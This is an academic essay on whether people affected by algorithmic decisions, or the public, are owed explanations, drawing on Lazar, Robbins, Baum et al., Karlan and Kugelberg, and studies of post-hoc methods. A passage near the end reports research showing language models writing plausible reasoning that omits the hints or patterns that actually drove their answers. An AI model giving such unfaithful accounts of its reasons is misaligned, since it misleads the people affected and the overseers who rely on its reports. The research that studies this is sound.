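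Cheon accepts all this about operators but adds that explanations should also make decision subjects' trust warranted. Following the philosopher Karen Jones, Cheon takes trustworthiness to require competence and responsiveness. Being responsive means treating the fact that someone is counting on you as a strong reason to do what they are counting on you for. A model can be competent but not responsive, so responsiveness has to come from the people and institutions around it. The applicant can't assess their responsiveness while the basis of their decisions is hidden. Cheon concludes that the bank owes explanations to the applicant as well as to its employee.

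Robbins and Cheon are closer than this suggests. Robbins allows that decision subjects should sometimes receive explanations for other ethical purposes, such as contesting a mistake or learning what would change the result. He denies only that such explanations give anyone control over the algorithm. The more serious difficulty for Cheon is that an explanation can support the applicant's trust even if she never receives it. A patient may reasonably trust a doctor who has understood the highlighted scan, and an applicant may reasonably trust a bank whose model an independent examiner has understood and found fair. Cheon even suggests that regulators might demand explicable systems on behalf of decision subjects. But no examiner can replace the applicant's knowledge of her own circumstances. She is the person most likely to notice that 0.42 should be 0.24, and that is a better reason than trust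 for sending her the explanation.

### The catch

Robbins objects more radically that we should require explanations for certain decisions, whoever or whatever makes them, rather than require AI in general to be explicable. He would ask his daughter to explain why she hit her brother but not why she suddenly started dancing, and it would be odd to conclude that children in general must be explicable. An algorithm that listens to emergency calls recognises cardiac arrest with 93% accuracy, compared with 73% for human operators, and is 30 seconds faster on average. Robbins thinks we should judge it by its accuracy, since in his view the worst it can do is miss a case that the operator might have missed anyway. It could do worse, however, if operators came to rely on it and stopped listening for themselves. Cheon's duty avoids most of this objection because it applies only in morally significant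 situations.

The catch in Robbins's title concerns decisions that do require explanations, such as refusing a loan. An explanation is useful only if somebody can check whether its considerations are acceptable. But Robbins argues that if people already know which considerations are acceptable, they can write them into an ordinary program and don't need machine learning. He concludes that they should automate such decisions only with rules that people have written.

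This inference is too quick, because a decision-maker can know which considerations are acceptable without knowing how much each should count. A bank may be sure that it can consider debts, income and credit history, and that it must ignore religion, without knowing whether a debt ratio of 0.42 matters more than a credit history of two years. Machine learning can estimate that from past loans. Robbins is right, however, that a list of acceptable factors isn't enough to check a complex model. Income is an acceptable factor, but a bank would still need to defend a model that lowered a person's score when her income rose.

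### An operator who can be responsible

Robbins assumes that the operator should be responsible for the decision. Baum, Mantel, Schmidt and Speith argue for this in *From Responsibility to Reason‑Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. In their main example, a human resources manager called Herbert has to fill a senior position, and April, a Black woman, applies. If Herbert rejected her because of her race and gender, she could rightly blame him. If a fully automated system rejected her for the same reasons, there might be nobody to blame, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

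Baum and colleagues give two reasons for closing the gap. First, people who may be blamed have an incentive to be careful. Second, justice seems to require that April be able to demand an acknowledgement and an apology from someone. Otherwise she would be in the position of a natural disaster victim, even though many people helped set up the system that harmed her.

She may not be able to blame the developer, or the managers who bought the system. So many people contribute to such a system that it is hard to say who is at fault, and possibly none of them could have foreseen this result. It may even be the least biased system anyone could build, in which case using it was not wrong. Baum and colleagues conclude that a human should usually make the final decision. They accept exceptions when the stakes are very low, or when there is too little time for a person to step in, as in a self-driving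 car.

Putting Herbert in charge isn't enough, because people are responsible only for what they are in a position to know they are doing. Someone who turns on a light and, through an unforeseeable fault, electrocutes a neighbour is responsible for turning on the light but not for the electrocution. If Herbert follows a biased recommendation from a system that a reputable body has accredited, he knows that he is rejecting April but can't know that he is discriminating against her. If he learned from an explanation that the system relied on her university, her hobbies and her postcode, he might notice that the university is historically Black and that most people in her neighbourhood are Black, and look more closely.

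Disagreements between Herbert and the system provide another argument. Suppose he ranks April among the top three because of her experience, her grades at Yale, her languages and her time abroad, and the system leaves her out. The system may be biased, or it may have detected that people with this combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so following the system or overruling it would be arbitrary. Baum and colleagues present this as a dilemma. When Herbert and the system agree, its recommendation is pointless, and when they disagree, he can't responsibly choose between them without an explanation.

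The claim about agreement is too strong. Suppose that half of all candidates are suitable, that Herbert and the system each judge suitability correctly 80% of the time, and that their errors are independent. They are both right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%, so when they agree they are right about 94% of the time (64 out of 68). Herbert therefore learns something from the agreement even without an explanation. When they disagree, they are equally likely to be right, as Baum and colleagues say. If the system were right 90% of the time, it would be right in about 69% of disagreements, and Herbert would have some reason to defer to it. Baum and colleagues concede that track records can sometimes settle the matter, but point out that it can be difficult to establish one for hiring.

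When Baum and colleagues refer to the system's "reasons", they mean information that plays a certain part in producing the output, whether or not the system is aware of anything. This makes their proposal less vulnerable to Graff's objection, since Herbert only has to compare that information with his own reasons.

As with reciprocity, the operator receives this explanation. April gains a person who can answer for the decision. Baum and colleagues think she also deserves an explanation, but their argument doesn't require Herbert to give her one.

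### Explaining as part of the job

These accounts all rely to some extent on the decision-maker's role. Hayes assigns the duty of transparency to people because of their relation to the system and to those it affects. Baum and colleagues mention that Herbert's position obliges him to look for the best candidate without discriminating. One could go further and say some roles include a duty to explain. A doctor owes her patient an explanation of the diagnosis, and a judge owes the defendant reasons for the sentence. A stranger who knew as much as they do would owe neither.

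If the duty comes with the role of lender, that would explain why the bank has to provide the information when other people who have it do not, a question that the argument from deliberative agency left open. The bank would also have the duty whether or not an employee confirms each refusal, because it is still the lender when software replaces the loan officer. It would have the duty even towards an applicant who could do nothing with the explanation.

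It is hard to say which duties a given role includes. Judges in many countries must give reasons, but employers commonly reject candidates without giving any, and few people think this is a failure to do their duty as employers. If custom determines what a lender's role involves, lenders could escape the duty to explain by all refusing to do it. If custom doesn't determine it, the duty must rest on moral reasons for lenders to explain, not on the role as it stands. Such reasons are easiest to find for judges, who act in the name of everyone subject to the law and exercise power over people who can't take their case elsewhere.

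## Duties to explain that are owed to the public

When a judge gives reasons for a sentence in open court, the defendant is not the only person with an interest in hearing them. The judge acts in the public's name, and members of the public may want to know whether he is using his power properly. Lazar argues that people who govern with AI likewise owe explanations to the whole political community, and not just to decision subjects. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

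1. Governments and companies use AI systems to govern people.
2. Governing power is normally permissible only if those who hold it use it in the right way and have the right to use it.
3. Neither condition is met unless competent members of the community can tell that it is.
4. They can tell only if the powerful are able to explain how they make decisions.
5. Therefore, those who govern with AI owe it to the community to be able to explain their decisions.

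### Power and governing

Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options or attitudes when they can't do the same to you. AI lets fewer people have larger effects on more lives. In the past, nobody could influence bail decisions across many American jurisdictions except through legislation or the courts. The head of the firm that makes COMPAS could now do so by telling the engineers to use a different measure of fairness.

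On his definition, to govern is to settle, implement and enforce the norms that determine how an institution functions. A welfare agency does this when it decides who gets a benefit, and so does a social media company when it decides which posts to remove. The bank that refused the loan applicant clearly has power over her, but it is harder to say whether it governs her. It set a cut-off and enforces it, but almost every firm has rules about whom it will do business with. It would be odd to say that a bakery governs its customers because it won't let them pay later. A single lender with many rivals is a marginal case at most, while a scoring firm whose figures nearly every lender uses seems much closer to governing.

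### Using power in the right way

Power is in tension with three values that Lazar calls democratic. When one person has power over others, those others are less free because they risk wrongful interference. They also stand below that person in a hierarchy, which threatens their equality, and they no longer decide together how their society works. A good enough purpose can outweigh these objections, but something regrettable remains. It is better to remove the objections, which requires good answers about what the power is for, who uses it and how.

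The "how" is procedural legitimacy. Those in power must stay within defined limits, follow clear rules that people know in advance, treat like cases alike, and face challenge and possible removal if they don't. The "who" is proper authority, which he assumes must come from democratic authorisation. These standards are strictest where the stakes are high and someone is governing. For example, a woman may have power over a man because he loves her and she doesn't love him, but she doesn't need a mandate for it.

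### Why the public must be able to tell

According to the publicity requirement, high-stakes governing power is legitimate and properly authorised only if reasonably competent members of the community can determine that it is. Lazar imagines a state that pursues good ends but whose citizens have no way to find out whether it follows its rules or where its powers came from. It seems wrong to call such a state legitimate.

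Part of the reason is practical, since people can't hold officials to limits if they can't tell when officials have crossed them. He also makes the bolder claim that people who can't tell whether they are being treated as equals are not equals. If a firm pays a woman exactly what it pays the men but keeps all salaries secret, her pay is equal, so in one sense the claim is false. But he is talking about social relations, which consist partly of how people understand them, and it is plausible that she and the men are not yet on an equal footing.

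In Lazar's view, authorisation resembles consent, which often has to be public to be effective. If a woman lends her car to a friend while she is abroad and tells nobody else, a neighbour who sees him driving it away has good reason to stop him. In another of his examples, a town uses a computer to pick 100 special litter constables at random. The system notifies them privately and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders a passer-by to pick up litter she didn't drop. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constable any authority, because nobody can verify his position.

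This example shows that people must be able to find out who has power. But a badge would be enough for that, and a constable with a badge need not explain why he stopped this passer-by. The duty to explain decisions must therefore come mainly from procedural legitimacy, and from the claim that a self-governing community needs some access to the reasons of those who act for it. Lazar compares a community without such access to someone who bases every decision on a horoscope. Even if things happen to go well, that person is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands them.

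The argument also affects who can complain. Suppose a welfare office applies a rule that no legislature approved, and refuses a benefit to a man who wouldn't have qualified under the proper rule either. He may have little to complain about, but everyone else has a complaint because the office has made its own law. On this argument, the duty is owed primarily to the community, though also to decision subjects whose freedom is at stake.

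A duty to explain decisions to the public requires less paperwork than a duty to explain them to each person they are about. The office making the decisions doesn't have to send an explanation with every one, as long as it can produce one when asked, and an account of the whole system may be enough. The office must write for a reasonably competent citizen, but it doesn't have to adapt the account to each reader.

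### What has to be explained

Lazar does not think citizens need to understand a model's internal workings. They need enough information to check the following:

- Which rules the system applies. Robodebt's averaging of incomes was a rule the government had no business applying.
- What evidence it uses. A person's browsing history plausibly shouldn't affect her credit, and a developer shouldn't train a facial recognition system on illicitly collected photographs.
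- Whether it treats like cases alike. A counterfactual that changes only a person's race can help to show this, though models are good at inferring race from other data.
- Whether its decisions are robust, so that a trivial change in the data would not reverse them.
- Whether it decides for the right reasons, for example by relying on causes and not mere correlations when the question is whether something was a person's fault.
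- Which people shaped the outcome, and who authorised them to do so.

Robustness, meaning whether an equally accurate model would make the same decision, is easy to overlook. Suppose a bank tests two models on 1,000 past borrowers. Each is right about roughly 840 of them, but the models disagree on 120. If an engineer picks one model arbitrarily, that choice may determine whether a loan is approved for about 12% of future applicants, and people could not learn this from any explanation of how the chosen model works.

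Questions about authorisation arise when governments leave enforcement to companies. Platforms are typically not liable for pirated material if they promptly remove it. They may have to pay damages if they leave a pirated film online but lose little by deleting a lawful video, so they remove too much. In Lazar's view, they are rewriting copyright law, which nobody authorised them to do. Explaining their algorithms would expose this lack of authority but would not remedy it.

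### Objections to Lazar's argument

Lazar argues that the powerful need to explain how they reached their decisions as well as show that the decisions are right, because showing that they are right addresses only what the power is for. People also need explanations of decisions that nobody can justify, and perhaps need those most.

Lazar gives two answers to Alex John London's objection that accuracy matters more than explanation. One is that the same reasoning would favour a wise dictator over a democracy. The other is that medicine, London's example, is unusual because trials can verify results, patients have reason to trust their doctors, and doctor and patient both want the patient to recover. If a judge detains a defendant because an algorithm predicts that he will be arrested again, nobody can find out whether the prediction was correct, and the defendant can't assume that the system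 serves his interests.

Some say that human decisions are just as opaque, but he replies that officials can describe the procedure they followed, the evidence they used and the rationale they gave without examining their private motives.

The objection that disclosure would help people game a system leads Lazar to a larger concession, that the community's representatives can receive the explanation in confidence, since it is owed to the community. A military that uses AI doesn't have to explain its decisions to the enemy, but it should explain them in a secure setting to the elected representatives who oversee it. De Laat (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, similarly concludes that full transparency is feasible only for oversight bodies, and normally inadvisable for the general public. But under the publicity requirement, competent citizens should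 be able to tell whether power is legitimate. If only a committee sees the evidence, citizens have to trust the committee. They would at least need to know that it exists, what it can demand and whether it was satisfied with the explanation. Otherwise its authority would be as doubtful as that of the litter constables.

Companies may also say that their users agreed to be governed when they accepted the terms of service. Lazar doubts that this agreement does much to justify governing them, because the data one person shares allow a company to draw conclusions about people who never agreed, and because leaving the digital world is too burdensome to be a reasonable alternative.

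### Reasons that everyone could accept

Publicity lets people see the reasons behind a system, but it doesn't determine which reasons are good enough. Some philosophers try to settle that with public reason, an idea associated with John Rawls. On this view, the rules citizens impose on one another must be justifiable by considerations that all reasonable citizens could accept, because citizens disagree deeply about religion and morality. Suppose a government loan fund uses a model that marks down breweries because the fund's directors think drinking is sinful. The fund could explain this rule clearly and still fail to justify it to someone who doesn't share the directors' faith.

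Reuben Binns applies public reason to algorithms. Pamuk reports in *Beyond Transparency* that Binns thinks algorithmic systems must be justified by values nobody can reasonably reject. On Da Silva's account, Jocelyn Maclure appeals to the same ideal and argues that AI nobody can explain fails to meet it. Binns's requirement is mainly about the content of a justification, while Maclure's argument, as Da Silva presents it, puts more weight on explainability itself. A ministry might meet Binns's requirement by defending its system's aims, data and error rates, even if it couldn't follow the model's calculations.

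Da Silva responds that public reason doesn't require strong explainability in medicine, because rigorous performance tests and checks by administrative agencies can meet the proper political standards. This argument is persuasive where patients of every outlook want the same thing from a treatment, but less so for parole or welfare, where people disagree about what the system should achieve. Karlan and Kugelberg, who deny that there is a general right to explanation, also reject arguments from public reason.

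Lazar allows that officials should perhaps act only on reasons nobody could reasonably reject, but thinks it matters more that their reasons are on the public record, where people can object to them. Pamuk is more critical of public reason, arguing that a test based on what idealised citizens would accept makes actual citizens passive recipients of justifications. Pamuk would have officials defend their systems in public, in partisan terms if they like, and face questions, protests and sanctions. This gives citizens a more active role, but an unpopular minority might prefer the stricter test, because a majority could be content with a partisan justification for treating the minority badly.

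### Answering to a regulator

Explaining decisions to one person at a time may do little to control an institution. Gillis and Simons (2019), in *Explanation < Justification*, argue that the aim should be systemic accountability, in which an institution has to justify its choices to a body that can penalise it for an inadequate justification. They imagine a driver who wakes up paralysed after a crash and asks why it happened. A report by her bed describes the forces that loosened her wheel and the molecular structure of the car's bodywork. The report may be accurate, but she wants to know why the wheel came off when the manufacturer had serviced the car a month earlier. They think explaining how a model works often misses the point in the same way, because the institution needs to defend its decision to build the system as it did.

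Duties to the public would require companies to answer questions about a system's goals, the outcome it predicts, the data and features it uses, and how staff interact with it. The choice of outcome alone can change which group is rated as riskier. Suppose that 30 of every 100 seasonal workers miss a loan payment but only 6 default, while 15 of every 100 salaried workers miss one and 8 default. A model that predicts missed payments will rate seasonal workers as twice as risky as salaried ones, while a model that predicts defaults will rate them as slightly safer. A seasonal worker who learned only how to raise her score would not learn that the bank could have chosen to predict a different outcome.

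Gillis and Simons want these answers to go to regulators because individuals struggle with even simple disclosures and can't detect discrimination from their own case. Regulators have the expertise and can act on wrongs too small for any one victim to pursue. But a regulator that approved of the bank's whole system would probably never notice that a clerk had typed 0.42 for 0.24. Gillis and Simons also admit that institutions of accountability, such as central banks, need not be democratic.

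Pamuk worries that technical disclosure gives power to experts. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a model to help staff decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. The county published much of its data and methods and commissioned outside evaluations, yet researchers still disagree about whether the model is biased against Black families and poor families. According to Pamuk, officials never defended their goals and trade-offs in a forum that could reach the families most affected.

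In Britain, by contrast, an explanation of a system's design had political consequences. When the pandemic led to the cancellation of A-level exams, the government used an algorithm to assign grades, based partly on each school's past results and each student's rank within the school. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools fared worst. Telling a student that a higher rank would have earned her a better grade would have hidden this pattern. Officials explained that they had wanted to limit grade inflation and keep the distribution of grades close to past averages, so people could connect those aims with the results. After protests, the head of the exams regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant resigned.

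Pamuk cites the case as an objection to Lazar, because the algorithm had proper authorisation, followed rules and broke no discrimination law. Lazar could reply that the public objected to what the power was used for, which his standards of legitimacy and authority were not meant to settle. He also says that value judgements built into a system should be public so that people can reject them, which means he would have required much the same explanation.

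### A ranking rule that barely affects any one user

Duties to explain that are owed to the public matter most where no individual has much at stake. Suppose a platform with 50 million users changes its ranking rule to favour posts that attract replies. Of the 200 posts each user sees a day, six now come from local newspapers instead of eight. Hardly anyone notices, but users collectively see 100 million fewer local news posts a day, and councils may escape the scrutiny they once faced.

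Vredenburgh's right to explanation doesn't cover a user who has lost two posts, because the stakes are too low. Her contractualist method doesn't add complaints together, so 50 million trivial complaints wouldn't change this. She could count living in a town with a poorly informed electorate as a burden on each resident, but people who have never opened the app bear this burden too, so the complaint would no longer be specific to users.

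In Lazar's view, the platform owes an explanation because its decisions, taken together, have a large effect on public debate. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Algorithms and the justification of power*, he is mainly concerned that people who design such systems can set society's direction, which undermines its ability to choose its own.

The explanation should concern the rule for ranking posts rather than one person's feed. Gillis and Simons imagine that Facebook gives users a tool for seeing how their feeds would change if they were of another race, lived in another state or liked fewer photographs of cats. Many users would feel that the company had explained itself, even though it had not said why it ranks posts by engagement. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020) come closer to what the public needs in *Transparency as design publicity*, where they propose that developers explain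 an algorithm as a product with a purpose, say how far it achieves that purpose and give evidence. The platform could say that it ranks posts to increase replies, and it could publish figures on the replies gained and the local news lost. It could give the exact weights only to a regulator, so that publishers could not exploit them.

In the loan case, by contrast, a small bank's refusal may change the applicant's life without affecting public debate. An explanation that satisfied the public could therefore give her nothing she can use.

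### Whether the community holds a right

Lazar's argument is about duties to the political community, and he describes Vredenburgh's individual right as complementary to it. But he also writes that people collectively have a right to determine who exercises power and how, and a right to know how their military uses AI. We should expect such collective rights if correlativity holds. Berry (2021), in *Explanatory Publics*, also writes of a "social right to explanation", which would require frameworks of knowledge to be justified.

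Pamuk reads Lazar differently, using a distinction from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron. In forensic accountability, people assess someone's conduct against an established norm, and the account is owed to no one in particular. In agent-centred accountability, an agent answers to a principal, who can choose the standards. Pamuk classifies Lazar's approach as forensic because it relies on familiar procedural standards, such as clear rules and non-discrimination. If so, the duty to explain would be undirected, and no one would hold a corresponding right. But a duty can have both fixed standards and a definite recipient. A club's treasurer owes the accounts to the members, even though accounting rules determine whether they are in order. Lazar says explicitly that duties of explanation are owed to the democratic polity.

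The community's claim might belong to it as a body or to each citizen separately, as each shareholder may have a claim to the same annual report. The difference would matter if a legislature voted to keep a welfare algorithm secret even from its own oversight committees. If the claim belonged to the community as a body, its representatives might seem able to waive it, while citizens' separate claims would survive the vote. Lazar could deny that even the community can waive it, because he thinks publicity is part of what makes power authorised. On either reading, one user can't release the platform from its duty by clicking "agree". And if an account of the system is enough to show that the system is legitimate, one citizen can't use the community's claim to demand an explanation of her own file.

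Lazar's argument gives people outside the community a weaker claim to an explanation. In March 2025, the US State Department announced that it would use AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for support for terrorist groups and revoke the visas of those it identified. Pamuk cites reports of 1,400 revocations in the first month and a half, and says the students received no evidence or grounds. On Lazar's argument, American citizens have a strong claim to know how the system works, since the government acts in their name. The students have some claim too, because the policy restricts their freedom, but they did not authorise the government and cannot vote it out. A confidential briefing to Congress might satisfy the citizens' claim without giving any of the students the reason for their visa's revocation.

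## The case against a general right or duty to explain

A sceptic could say that those students need a government that revokes visas only on good evidence and a judge who can overturn its mistakes, rather than a right to explanation. *No right to an explanation*, by the philosophers Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg, makes the most general argument of this kind. They consider three versions of the right: to an explanation of a particular bureaucratic decision, to an explanation that public reason requires, and to a higher-level explanation of a whole system of automated decisions. They argue that each is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to get what people want from it.

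### Three ways for a right to fail

The loan case can illustrate all three failings. If the law already lets the applicant see the data the bank holds about her and have a person review the refusal, she would find the mistyped 0.42 herself, and a right to explanation would be superfluous. If the model has millions of parameters, nobody can give her an account of it that is both complete and intelligible. And if she suspects that the bank discriminates against women, an auditor who can see every file will find out whether it does sooner than she could from an explanation of her own refusal.

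Whether an explanation is superfluous depends on what other protections people have. The students whose visas the State Department revoked reportedly received no evidence, so an explanation would not have duplicated anything they already had.

Karlan and Kugelberg accept that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are "too rare and scattered" to support anything as weighty as a right. Rarity may matter less than they suggest, because nobody can tell in advance which decisions are mistaken. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 applicants a year, 20 of them by mistake. Access to their data exposes 12 of the mistakes, and explanations would expose the other 8. At €5 each, explaining all the refusals costs €5,000, or €625 for each additional mistake exposed, which is cheap if the loan was for a house. Similarly, everyone has a right of appeal, although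 it helps only the minority whom a court has wronged. The argument from rarity therefore succeeds only if explanations are also expensive or ineffective.

### Asking a machine for its reasons

Advocates of explanation want people to be able to check decisions for fairness, protect their own autonomy and judge whether a system harms society. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that an explanation can serve these purposes only if it identifies difference makers, the factors without which the decision would have gone the other way.

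To judge an AI-based system, people often need to know why a difference maker counts as well as what it is. Suppose a lender tells a woman that it refused her a mortgage because she lacked a long loan history. The lender may treat a long history as a sign that people use credit responsibly, or only as a sign of wealth. Relying on it as a sign of wealth is arguably less fair, but the difference maker is the same either way. Or suppose YouTube recommends a conspiracy video to a man because it resembles what he watched before. This seems harmless until he learns that the resemblance counts because people who watch such videos tend to binge.

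According to Taylor, this makes the right very hard to satisfy. Complex systems may not yield reliable difference makers, and requiring only that an explanation exist in principle would not help, since the aim was to give it to actual people. Reasons are even harder to supply. People ask for reasons to understand one another and hold one another to account, and asking an automated system for them is like asking a cloud why it rained on you. *An Uninterpretable Right* calls the rights to explanation in the EU's AI Act and data protection law a "reassuring but ultimately misleading" response to a deep mismatch between legal and machine reasoning.

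A right to reasons would also apply far beyond software. Banks, hospitals, schools and police forces would face more scrutiny than actuaries or bank managers ever did. Taylor doesn't consider this upheaval an objection in itself, but a right that imposes such a burden needs a very strong justification. Vredenburgh proposes general rules and free experts to try to keep the burden tolerable.

The lender is the obvious source of reasons, because it chose the model and can stop using it. Taylor agrees that a system may have reasons by proxy in this way, but points out that companies usually hide their reasons too. Unlike a cloud, though, a bank could choose to say why it uses loan history. If silence excused a bank from giving reasons, any bank could avoid giving them by being secretive. The problem is more serious when the bank itself doesn't know why loan history matters, because the model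 found a pattern that nobody has explained. The bank can then say only that loan history predicts repayment, and has to defend using it on that basis alone.

Taylor recommends evaluating systems by what they do. If a system consistently favours the rich or makes sentencing more racist, people have grounds to object without knowing how it works. The philosopher Kate Manne similarly defined misogyny by what women face instead of by what misogynists feel. Taylor acknowledges that it is unclear how well information about outcomes would protect autonomy. It could offer some protection. If a bank published that it approved 71% of applicants with debt ratios under 0.36 and 38% of those with ratios over 0.40, this would help anyone planning to borrow. But an applicant could not learn from such figures, or from a regulator's review of the whole system, that her own file contained a typing error.

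### When nobody can list the criteria in advance

Another objection comes from Cordasco and Véliz (*Journal of Business Ethics*, 2026), who ask whether people's interest in informed self-advocacy can support a general right to explanation. An explanation serves this interest only if it is reliable, meaning that it tracks the truth, and verifiable, meaning that someone else can check it. Cordasco and Véliz argue that these two requirements conflict with accuracy in open-ended settings, where decision-makers have to discover their criteria because they can't set them in advance. They find this conflict in human decisions and a structurally similar one in AI systems.

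An editor choosing among first novels is in roughly this position. She may realise only at the fortieth manuscript that she is looking for a certain kind of narrator, and she may choose well without being able to say what kind. If she had to give every rejected author reasons that an outsider could verify, she would be tempted to rely on length, genre and the sales of similar books, and would probably choose worse novels. Or she could choose as before and make up checkable reasons afterwards, but her explanations would be unreliable.

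Lending is less open-ended than publishing, because the bank knows that it wants repayment and has to discover only what predicts it. Hiring for a new kind of job is more like publishing. The argument is therefore strongest against explanations of hiring decisions, for which Vredenburgh already accepts a fairly abstract account, and weakest against explanations of credit decisions, for which she wants more detail.

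Some loss of accuracy may also be acceptable. Suppose a welfare office that had to give verifiable reasons decided 35 claims in 1,000 wrongly instead of 30, but the reasons helped claimants get 12 of the 35 mistakes corrected. Only 23 mistakes would remain. A critic would need to show that requiring explanations causes more errors than it helps people correct, and whether it does will vary between institutions.

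Cordasco and Véliz still think organisations sometimes owe people a full explanation for the sake of legality, fairness or trust. A tax office, for instance, has to show that the law authorises its demand, whether or not the taxpayer wants to advocate for anything. So their argument removes one basis for a general right but leaves duties to explain that rest on other grounds.

### Accuracy in medicine and the double standard

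Alex John London (2019) argues that medicine should put accuracy first to avoid harming patients. Where doctors don't understand the causes of a disease, a less accurate system may leave some patients undiagnosed and send others for unnecessary tests. Medicine has always used treatments that work for unknown reasons. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, give the example of paracetamol, which people have trusted for decades although researchers still don't fully understand how it relieves pain.

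Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, describes and replies to some later versions of London's argument. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma hold that a doctor may rely on a system's output if a reliable process produced it. A good test score is not enough to make a process reliable in their sense. For example, a system that identified criminals from photographs of their faces might score well, but it would not be reliable, because experts know that the shape of a face does not indicate criminality. Maya Krishnan argues that nobody needs explanations to detect discrimination, because it shows up in the distribution of outcomes.

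The example of the faces suggests a difficulty for this position. No one can know that a system relies on unsuitable evidence without knowing what evidence it relies on. That is easy to know when the only input is a photograph, but when the input is a form with 200 items, finding out takes something very like an explanation.

London also asked why AI should have to meet a higher standard than doctors do. Zerilli and colleagues had argued in 2018 that many demands for transparency hold algorithms to a standard that people could not meet. Babic and colleagues add that courts work without knowing anyone's real motives. An American appeals judge reviews the reasons in the trial judge's opinion, even if she suspects that he sided with the police because he used to be a prosecutor. Karlan and Kugelberg argue that advocates of the right, without good reason, demand more justification for some automated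 decisions than for similar policies based on social or natural science.

We could remove a double standard by holding people to a higher standard instead of holding machines to a lower one, and the double standard might also be justified. Taylor notes that Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a stricter standard of transparency for automated systems. Pamuk gives some reasons for treating people and machines differently. In her example, a child protection system tells parents what they must do to keep their child, which might be to stop drinking, get psychiatric treatment or move house. Parents can argue with a caseworker who says such things, and her advice will usually make sense to them, but they can't argue with an algorithm and would have little choice but to obey it. Each family that obeyed would also make the system's predictions look better, which would make the system harder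 to reform.

Pamuk treats this as an objection to counterfactual explanations in particular. Such explanations help people get what they want, but also give the state more power over how they live. This seems right about parents who might lose a child. It is less convincing about a loan applicant who learns that she needs a debt ratio of 0.36, since that requirement applied to her before she knew about it.

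### Whether the explanations are true

Much of this dispute assumes that somebody could give the applicant a true explanation. With an opaque model, the bank would probably have to use a post-hoc method, which wouldn't guarantee a true explanation. Babic and colleagues compare LIME's simple stand-in for a complex model to a straight line that touches a curve at one point. The stand-in may describe how the model treats one applicant but be quite wrong about another.

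SHAP uses a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. In an example from Babic and colleagues, Alice and Bob share a taxi that costs $20. If Alice books first, the fare is $10, and adding Bob costs another $10. If Bob books first, the fare is $15, and adding Alice costs another $5. Each person should pay the average of their amounts in the two orders, which is (10 + 5)/2 = $7.50 for Alice and (10 + 15)/2 = $12.50 for Bob. SHAP treats the items on an application form as the passengers and the model's score as the fare.

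These shares can be calculated correctly and still mislead someone who acts on them. Suppose the average score is 0.78, and a model takes off 0.07 only if an applicant has both heavy debts and a short credit history. The calculation considers the two factors in both orders and attributes the whole deduction to whichever comes second, so each factor's average share is (0 + 0.07)/2 = 0.035. If an applicant who scored 0.71 paid off her debts, her score would rise to 0.78, above the 0.75 she needs. But she might infer from the shares that it would rise only to 0.745, and give up.

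*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) summarises the evidence against these methods. Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved that widely used methods, including SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a neural network behaves. Other researchers proved that finding an explanation that is both interpretable and faithful is computationally intractable for most non-trivial models. Oh still defends post-hoc methods in science, where researchers can treat an explanation as a hypothesis and test it. The applicant can test the bank's explanation only by changing her finances and applying again.

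Language models can give fluent reasons for their answers, but these may not be the reasons that determined the answers. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it that hardly ever mentioned the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on newer models by adding hints to the questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. If a bank used such a model to score applicants and write its decision letters, a letter might give an applicant's debts as the reason for her rejection when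 the model had rejected her because of her postcode.

### What people do with explanations

Even a true explanation is useless to someone who doesn't look at it. *When people rely on A.I. to avoid ethical challenges* (2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants acted as loan officers. They used an AI system's predictions of who would default to decide whether to approve real $10,000 loans from a private American lender. Chan found that people avoid evaluating an algorithm's rationale if doing so causes them moral discomfort. This is a problem for Brand and Nannini and for Baum and colleagues, who want the operator to have an explanation so that he can take responsibility. An operator who would rather not know why the model marked someone down can leave the explanation unread, so for their arguments to work in practice, he would need a duty to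 read it.

An accurate system can also make people less careful. Buijsman reports a 2022 experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters evaluate 44 job candidates with AI help. Recruiters whose system was right 85% of the time did worse than those whose system was right 75% of the time. They also spent less time on the task and clicked on less. Buijsman uses this result against London and his successors, who care about outcomes. Where a person makes the final decision, a more accurate system doesn't necessarily produce more accurate decisions.

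Explanations may not help the people who receive them. In several experiments that Buijsman reviews, people who were shown counterfactuals or rankings of a model's features made decisions that were little or no better. Buijsman replies that these people were also no better at predicting what the system would do, so the supposed explanations had not made them understand it. That is a fair reading of the experiments, but it makes the claim that explanations help harder to test. If anything that fails to help is not really an explanation, no experiment could count against the claim. A fair test needs a measure of understanding that is independent of how well people decide.

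In some studies, though, explanations reduced overreliance on AI. Nicolas Spatola had people solve reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either answers alone or answers with explanations. Those who saw only answers relied on the chatbot more and kept relying on it after it became less accurate. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) and Sander de Jong and colleagues (2025) designed explanations that made it easier to check a system's answer, and people then accepted fewer wrong answers.

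The successful explanations seem to have worked because checking the answer took less effort than working it out from scratch. If so, the type of explanation matters a great deal. An applicant can compare a recorded debt ratio of 0.42 with her bank statements in a few minutes, but she and the operator can do little to check that her debts contributed −0.06 to her score. However, these experiments all studied people who use a system's advice. Vredenburgh's argument needs evidence that explanations help people whom a system turns down to win appeals or to get a loan at the second attempt, which the experiments did not test.

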